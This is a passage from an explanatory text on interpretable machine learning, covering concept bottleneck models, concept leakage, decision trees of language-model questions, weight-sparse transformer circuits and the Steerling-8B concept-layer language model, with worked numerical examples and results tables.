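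The standard version of this design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept network g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and a decision part f makes the prediction from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). The training data must give the value of every concept as well as the correct answer. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

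The prediction loss measures errors in the final answer, and the concept loss adds up the errors on the individual concepts. If λ is zero, nothing trains the scores to match the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Suppose one photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, which is black with a red patch on each wing, and the patch is in shadow. The concept network might give "black back" a score of 0.95 and "red wing" a score of only 0.20 (these scores and the weights below are invented). The decision part then calculates a weighted sum for each species:

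- red-winged blackbird: 1 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.75
- Brewer's blackbird: 2 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.20 = 1.90

The model predicts Brewer's blackbird, which has no red. Anyone who looks at the scores can see that the mistake came from the wing.

The researchers trained the two parts in three ways and compared the resulting models with a network trained without a concept loss. They also tested the models on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The table shows the share of species predictions that were wrong and the typical error in the knee grade.

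| Training | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: decision part learns from the true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential: decision part learns from the concept network's scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint: both parts learn together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The bottleneck can also protect against misleading patterns. When the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%.

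### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who notices the red patch can correct the prediction without retraining the model or knowing the name of the species. They change the blackbird's score for "red wing" from 0.20 to 1, which raises the sum for red-winged blackbird to 4.95.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, but it took several to make a large difference, partly because the researchers picked the attributes at random.

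The bird results are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. They cleaned up the attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. The corrected values therefore describe the species rather than the individual bird, and each one reveals part of the answer. The simulation also assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

Corrections helped most in models whose parts were trained independently, although these models were slightly less accurate without corrections. Their decision part had learned from true concept values, which are what a person supplies when making a correction. In one jointly trained X-ray model that put very little weight on the concept loss, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Its decision part had evidently learned to use information in the scores other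 than the concepts.

### What a score of 0.73 can hide

Suppose the concept network gives "red wing" a score of 0.73 for a photograph of a cardinal. The score depends on everything that makes the photograph more or less like the training photographs of red wings, including the light, the pose and the shape of the bird, so it should not be read as a 73% probability that the wing is red. If cardinals usually score about 0.73 and summer tanagers about 0.91, the decision part can tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 0.8, even though both birds have red wings.

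This is concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer y that the soft scores ĉ add to the hard yes/no concepts c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H, the entropy from the first section, measures the uncertainty that remains about the species. If the two birds are equally common and "red wing" is the only concept, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

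Leakage makes corrections unreliable. If someone sees that the cardinal's wing is red and raises the score from 0.73 to 1, the correct prediction will change to "summer tanager".

Leakage can happen even without joint training, which rewards the concept network for passing on anything useful. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Without leakage, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time because the scores still varied with the shape of the digit.

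Another of their experiments left out a concept. The task was to say whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have different signs, the answer depends on the third number. A model that used the true yes/no values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The concept model, trained jointly, reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

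Later work turned these observations into routine tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts and checks whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing, as it should if the model relies on their meaning. It also gives the decision part the true concepts, which should not lower its accuracy. By these tests, an earlier design called LF-CBM leaks strongly.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this score to several designs. The original concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers, scored 0.098. A third design, ECBM, scored close to zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from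 its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not prove that the concepts explain the decision.

The obvious remedy, rounding every score to yes or no before the decision, removes the difference between 0.73 and 0.91, but it also removes the accuracy that came from leakage. In the task with three numbers, the AUC can't exceed 0.875 unless someone adds the missing concept. On the birds, the nearest comparison in the table is the 4.1-point difference between joint training and independent training, where the decision part learned from yes/no values.

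Rounding does not fully solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could together capture a good deal about an image. They also point out that a large gap between soft and hard concepts suggests that the list of concepts is missing something.

### A tree that names birds

Many concept models use a small neural network to make the decision, so the readable concepts feed into another black box. Schwartz and colleagues replaced this network with a decision tree on CUB-200. The tree takes the same 112 attributes as input, in the form of hard concepts, and has eight levels, which allows up to 256 leaves for the 200 species. They used CART-and-convert, the simplest of their three methods, to choose which leaves defer to a black box.

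In two photographs of kingfishers, for example, the concept network detects a black bill, black upperparts, a breast that is not black and a bill that is not "all-purpose". The tree then tests whether the back is grey. For one bird the answer is no, and the tree goes on to identify it correctly as a green kingfisher. For the other the answer is yes. After two more tests, on the forehead and on whether the bill is dagger-shaped, it reaches a leaf that defers to the black box, which correctly identifies it as a belted kingfisher.

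The tree matched the accuracy of a soft concept model whose decision network has about 60,000 parameters, while classifying 57% of the photographs itself. For those photographs, the path through the tree is a sufficient explanation of the decision.

The other 43% depend on an image network with 22.2 million parameters that goes straight from pixels to species without using the concepts. Correcting a concept by hand can send one of these photographs to a different leaf, but it can't change what the image network predicts. So the experiment shows only that a small tree can replace the 60,000 parameters for a little over half of the birds when the much larger image network handles the rest.

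Even for the 57%, the explanation starts from concepts that a separate network estimates from the pixels. That network is the same type as the black box, and nobody can read it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a path can therefore misdescribe the bird even when the species is right.

### Trees of questions for text

Someone has to label the concepts in a bottleneck model, which is expensive. A language model can answer questions about a text without such labels, so researchers have used it as the concept detector. (Concept layers can also go inside a language model, as in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which a later section covers.)

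*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method that uses the language model only during training. For each test in the tree, CART finds the most useful phrase, such as "not good". The method then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that make the split worse. The finished tree just checks whether a text contains one of the listed phrases, so a person can verify every step without trusting a neural network.

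These trees were more accurate than ordinary ones but less accurate than an additive model built in a similar way. That additive model was 4 to 6 points less accurate than BERT, a small language model, after training on the same tasks. A list of phrases also cannot recognise irony or unusual wording.

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) keeps using the language model after training. Each node sends the model a prompt, and the answer determines the next prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy on 13 datasets was 73.1% for a single prompt containing worked examples and 84.8% for the tree, which needed an average of 6.6 prompts per text. But the nodes in these trees were also sets of worked examples, which the researchers acknowledge are hard to interpret. Other versions use questions that a person can read, such as whether the emotion in a tweet is love.

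More recent trees consist entirely of readable questions. In Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), *ACT*, each node starts with a neutral question that contains nothing about the task. The method then repeats these steps up to 20 times:

1. The language model answers the question for every training text, which splits the texts into two groups.
2. The program measures how mixed the groups are, as CART does.
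3. The language model compares the texts that the question sorted correctly with those it sorted wrongly, and describes the difference.
4. It rewrites the question to take this into account.

The node keeps the question that gave the purest groups. The table shows average accuracy with four small language models. The "optimised prompt" comes from DSPy, a program that picks the best worked examples from the training data. The tree of words tests how prominent single words are in the text and uses no language model.

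| Task | Direct use | Optimised prompt | Tree of questions | Tree of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, from patients' descriptions | 62.3% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| Spam | 89.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules | 84.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 54.1% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| Film reviews | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 66.8% |

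The tree beat direct use on all five tasks, but unlike direct use, it had learned from labelled examples. It led the optimised prompt, a fairer comparison, by an average of 4.7 points. Most of that lead came from the tuberculosis and bank tasks, where general knowledge seems to help less than patterns in the data. A prediction on the tuberculosis data took only about three questions.

Choosing questions to suit the data appears to improve accuracy. Grari and colleagues also tried a plain concept bottleneck, in which the language model listed relevant concepts and labeled each text with them, and CART then built a tree from those labels. This method was 8 to 37 points less accurate than the tree of questions.

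In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) used a weighted sum instead of a tree. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes/no questions, answered them for each text and replaced the least useful ones over 15 rounds. Using the model directly worked better for sorting news by topic (89.7% against 81.3%), but the ten questions worked slightly better for recognising emotions (41.0% against 38.7%) and much better for judging credit risk (69.0% against 50.7%).

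On the credit data, direct use labelled 77–85% of borrowers as risky, so it did little better than guessing. Some of the questions that worked were ordinary thresholds, such as whether the borrower had at least one insolvent account. A CART tree could apply those to the original table without a language model. Each test set had only about 100 cases, so the small lead on emotions is weak evidence.

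### Trees of questions for images

Trees of questions have done badly on photographs. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) gave three models that accept images a tree for each of four datasets. A tree for traffic signs might start with questions about the sign's shape, followed by questions about what is inside it. With the basic prompts, asking directly for the class was more accurate than using the tree in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the best of the three, which is now well behind current models.

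| Dataset | Direct question | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 91.5% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 72.8% | 46.7% |

One cause was perception, since the models answered the tree's questions 9.5 to 13.8 points more accurately when given the class name than when given the photograph. Another was the tree itself, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the correct class. The program also could not match some answers to a branch because of their form.

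The trees were also made differently from those of Grari and colleagues. A language model wrote them from the class names and a person checked their logic, but nobody selected the questions for how reliably the models could answer them. The number of loops in a digit, for example, may divide the classes neatly and still be a poor test if the model often miscounts. Mesabah and colleagues therefore suggest choosing questions by how well a model can answer them from the image, and do not conclude that trees of questions must fail.

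### How far to trust the concept detector

A tree is more sensitive to a wrong concept than a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues' independent model got 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, about four of the 112 in a typical photograph. The weighted sum still identified 76% of the birds, since one error among 112 often makes no difference. In a tree, any error along the path sends the bird down the wrong branch. If errors were independent and equally common for all attributes, 24% of paths with eight tests would contain at least one error.

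The design does make such errors easier to find. Unlike the labels in neural-backed trees, the concepts are named before training, so people can measure how often the detector gets each one right. They can also check a single case by comparing the bird or the patient's description with the answers on the path through the tree.

This check is less reliable when the concept is loosely defined. Most people would agree on whether a patient reports coughing up blood, but whether pain counts as "severe" depends on the language model's threshold. The question is readable, but that threshold is not written down anywhere. Grari and colleagues also warn that the language model may give inconsistent or invented answers.

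For the same reason, these trees are harder to edit safely than the bank's tree, where debt and income come from the records. A loan officer who changes a leaf in a tree of questions knows only that the change affects people for whom the language model gives certain answers. If the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version, some of those answers may change, and applicants may get different decisions even though the tree is the same.

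## Does forcing most weights to zero make a language model readable?

When a neural network answers the questions in a decision tree, a reader can follow the tree but not how the network reaches each answer. Weight-sparse training is meant to make the network itself readable by giving each neuron very few connections. Each neuron in an ordinary (dense) language model connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes networks with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

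Forcing most weights to zero should bring a network closer to a decision tree. A test in the bank's tree checks one feature and affects only the branches below it. A neuron with three incoming connections is a little more complicated, but a person can still list its inputs and trace where they come from.

Having few connections should also discourage superposition. A concept spread over 20 neurons needs connections to and from all 20, so a network with few connections does better using one neuron for it. Forcing weights to zero also removes noise that makes a network harder to interpret. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, examines how a one-layer transformer completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". It is unclear which weights help with this completion and which only add noise that the model tolerates. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *the difference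 between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing weights to zero is a straightforward way to rule out such noise.

### Training and pruning

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and five colleagues train transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the others to zero. For example, if half of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are kept, they become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the weights that were kept.

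Training starts with a dense network. Over the first half of training, the share of weights allowed to be nonzero falls steadily, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The researchers then look for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must continue a line with "in" after "for" and with a colon after "while". A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons and other single numbers that the layers read, compute or write, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. To find it, a program gives every node an on/off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

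task loss + c × number of nodes left on,

where c sets the price of a node. Switching a node off fixes its output at its average over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. The circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The measure of readability is the number of edges, averaged over the tasks.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

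A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it starts with. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in three steps.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
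2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back over the earlier tokens. It multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by one from each earlier token (the key), and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average a third number (the value) from each token. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
3. The sign of this average determines which mark the model predicts.

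As an invented example, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10) = 0.94. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94.

A person can follow this about as easily as the bank's tree. But the circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Some nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data, while others also respond to unrelated things.

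### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

Another circuit determines whether to end a list with one bracket, as in the flat list [1, 2], or two, as in the nested list [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is above a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.10, and a nested list with two has 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would probably close it with only one bracket.

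Gao and colleagues found that the full model, with no nodes switched off, makes this mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also made the first mistake on long lists. These results are good evidence that Gao and colleagues understood the mechanism, because their explanation predicted errors on inputs they had not used to find it.

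The researchers picked three circuits because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed redundant parts by hand. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so someone who did not already know the task would probably struggle to find the circuit. The researchers only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

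### Moving the frontier with a wider network

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, the researchers matched them by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at every level of task performance. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely hurt task performance, which suggests that the rest of the network could not easily replace them.

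For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Choosing a smaller tree for the bank involves the same trade-off. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves this trade-off, giving smaller circuits and a more capable model.

Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons, and 10,000 of its million weights are non-zero. Each neuron then has ten connections on average. Doubling the number of channels and neurons while keeping 10,000 non-zero weights lowers that average to five. The matrix now has four million positions, so there are more ways to arrange those weights during training, which makes the network more expressive.

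Longer training did not have the same effect. More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### The price in computing power

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other units. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones.

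The researchers also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even the smallest GPT-2 has more than that. Steerling-8B, which the next section covers, reached 8 billion parameters by using named concepts instead.

Gao's team therefore does not expect to train frontier models this way, but hopes to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and learn from them which patterns to look for in larger models. The patterns will carry over only if dense and sparse models work in similar ways. Both kinds predict the same tokens poorly, but this is weak evidence of that similarity, since the same might be true of any two good models of the same text.

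### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

A more direct approach is to train a sparse model to explain a particular dense model. The two models have the same number of layers, and "bridges" between them translate the signals in one into signals in the other. Training has three aims besides predicting text:

- The bridges should translate the two models' signals accurately in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
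- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

If this works, a person can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it and carry the change over to the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse model's "type of mark" channel to the value for a single mark. Carrying this change over made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker for a similar edit to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon.

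These tests show that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Such an edit is a form of activation steering, which can work without anyone understanding the network. The team suggests using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take less work than explaining a whole model.

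Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, also trained sparse models with bridges to a dense one. The models had only two layers and learned from simple stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe the design as a sparse core with a dense output head that gives a better trade-off than fully sparse training, but Drori mentions no such head and reports no such comparison. None of Drori's experiments used the bridges, so they provide little evidence about whether combining sparse and dense models helps.

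*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) mentions another method that starts from an existing dense model and rewrites each of its weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones. This too has produced smaller circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour equally well.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tried to describe when each weight matters across all of a model's text. They removed one weight at a time, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for recognising such places.

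A rule must cover no more than half of the text and pass two tests. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's total error by 100 units. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 of those units, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model passed easily with the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Restoring the weight only at those tokens undid the whole increase in error, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it.

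The table shows how many of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that worked on new text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories. The share of explained weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed in the sparse models. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

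Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Some may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. A decision tree provides both by design, because the path to a test determines when it applies and the test itself is the computation.

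### Letting only a few neurons respond

Another kind of sparsity leaves the weights dense but keeps most neurons inactive at each step. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model of this kind on TinyStories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active for each token. The idea is that a neuron that is active so rarely has to specialise.

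In a test of readability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated it most. It then used each description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. For a dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one, it was right 66.7% of the time, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

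The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them left about 20% of it. They included neurons for single words, for a hungry character and for verbs. Of 15 further prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These counts are not comparable with those for OpenAI's circuits, because each covers a single prediction and leaves out the edges. Every neuron still takes all 256 numbers that enter its layer as input.

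Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of neurons that may respond. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. This is a much lower price than for sparse weights, although nobody knows whether the formula holds beyond small models of children's stories.

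The researchers also used the model to test superposition on real text. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones, as the theory of superposition predicts. For example, one combined words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

### Is a small circuit a fair measure of understanding?

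The 20 tasks are far simpler than most uses of language models. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve many more than two neurons. Gao's team also expects circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and accepts that some behaviour may have no simple description.

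Counting edges can also make a sparse model look simpler than it is. Ten nodes that feed into ten others have 100 edges in a dense network, but only about ten if nine in ten weights are zero, even if the number of things to understand is the same. Zhang found this in image models. Removing 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights left circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but the circuits' share of all nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.8%.

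Zhang's image models were made sparse only after training and were not made wider, so the result does not refute OpenAI's. Drori counted circuit nodes in three language models trained to be sparse. All three had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, and two of them did on the third.

Dense models may also be more readable than they appear. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a computation in a dense model takes about as few neurons as it takes features from a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to split a model's signals into cleaner features.

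By another measure, forcing more weights to zero can make a network less readable. A node is easiest to explain if it is either on or off, so Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of two values and measured how much performance fell. In networks of a given size, it generally fell more when fewer weights were non-zero. So although fewer connections gave smaller circuits, more of the information was in the exact strength of each signal. The bracket circuit, for example, represents the depth of nesting by the size of one number.

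A more serious problem is that pruning can produce a circuit the model does not use. Because the program adjusts thousands of switches to get the right answers on one task, it may assemble a new solution from whatever parts are available. Drori tested this with a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

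In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore use the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time then, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced an accurate circuit. Many of these circuits followed the wrong rule and almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

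These circuits were small and accurate on their task, but they described the model incorrectly, a problem distilled trees can also have. This is partly because the training objective rewards correct answers. Zhang instead trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes.

The results also depend on how the other nodes are switched off. Transformers rescale their signals to a standard size, so when most nodes are off, the remaining ones have more influence than they did in the full model. When Drori prevented this, the circuits became much larger. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) extracted circuits from ordinary language models by giving all other connections the signals from an altered prompt. When those connections carried average signals instead, some circuits for completing Python documentation had zero accuracy.

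OpenAI's circuits are probably more faithful than Drori's. Drori set unused nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but now thinks setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes instead of ten. But OpenAI's circuits don't pass the strictest test either, in which the unused nodes may take any values that occur in the training data. One reader of Drori's post suggested going further and letting an adversary choose which unused nodes to switch off, so that a circuit could not depend on a lucky combination.

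## Can a large language model be made to speak through named concepts?

Weight-sparse training has so far given readable circuits only in small language models. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters and keeps an ordinary dense transformer. Its readable part is a concept bottleneck between the transformer and the step that chooses words. The bird model in an earlier section used the same idea, but with 112 attributes instead of 33,732 named concepts.

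### Atlas, a library of concepts

No existing list of concepts covered web pages, code, mathematics and research papers, so Guide Labs built one with an automatic system called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A program splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each.
2. A language model writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering things such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produces 14 million different tags.
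3. A clustering program sorts the tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. The language model rates how coherent each group is, and about 17,000 fail.
4. The language model names the remaining groups and merges those that mean nearly the same thing.
5. A smaller network learns from 2.3 million chunks to recognise the concepts, then labels all 11 billion chunks of training text.

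Nearly all the concepts are topics, such as tenancy law. About 38% belong to science and 8% to medicine. The labels are only moderately accurate. A language model rated the relevance of the labels from the last step on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94.

### How a word's score divides

For each position in the text, a transformer produces a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model takes the inner product of h with a stored list for each word, and the result is that word's score. Steerling-8B first writes h as a sum of three parts:

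h = k + u + ε.

The known part, k, comes from the named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. The layer multiplies each concept's direction by its activation and adds up the results. The unknown part, u, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds in training. The remainder, ε, is what is left of h. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

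An inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products with its parts, so each word's score divides exactly among those parts. In an invented example, suppose the text so far is "The landlord refused to return my" and the hidden state has just two numbers, (3, 2). The stored lists are (2, 1) for "deposit" and (−2, 6) for "calls".

| Part | Activation × direction | Score for "deposit" | Score for "calls" |
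|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Known: telephone calls | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| One unknown concept | 0.8 × (1, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A lead of two points makes "deposit" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "calls", and more than half of the score for "deposit" comes from the tenancy law concept. Removing only that concept's contribution changes the scores to 3.5 for "deposit" and 4.2 for "calls", which makes "calls" about twice as likely as "deposit".

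Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than strictly from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words. The mask also gives the model a familiar way to represent a missing word, which helps measure how much each word of the prompt mattered.

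### Teaching the layer its concepts

The labels record that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which word. Training therefore combines the activations at the different tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ).

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss penalises the difference between it and the label. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones do not, and an independence loss penalises overlap between known and unknown concepts. The fourth loss is the usual error in predicting text.

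To limit concept leakage, training at first feeds the true labels forward in place of the predicted activations. It does this less often as training goes on and stops by the end of a second stage, called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model. Training also drops the remainder at random so the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

The original design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), rebuilt the hidden state from the known and unknown concepts alone, without a remainder. In a later experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the remainder lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 36% to 31%. Guide Labs decided to keep the remainder.

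### Raising and lowering a concept

Guide Labs strengthens a concept by adding the concept's direction to the transformer's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. This is activation steering, except that the direction is already one of the model's parameters, so nobody has to estimate it after training.

Lowering a concept takes an extra step, because subtracting its direction makes related words less likely but also makes words that point the opposite way more likely. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore reduce only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely.

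Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and had another language model judge the results. Steering raised the average score for concept presence from 0.015 to 0.783, while the text kept 84% of its quality score.

Madsen and colleagues also compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. They used 72 concepts and scored presence and quality from 0 to 2. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

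| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

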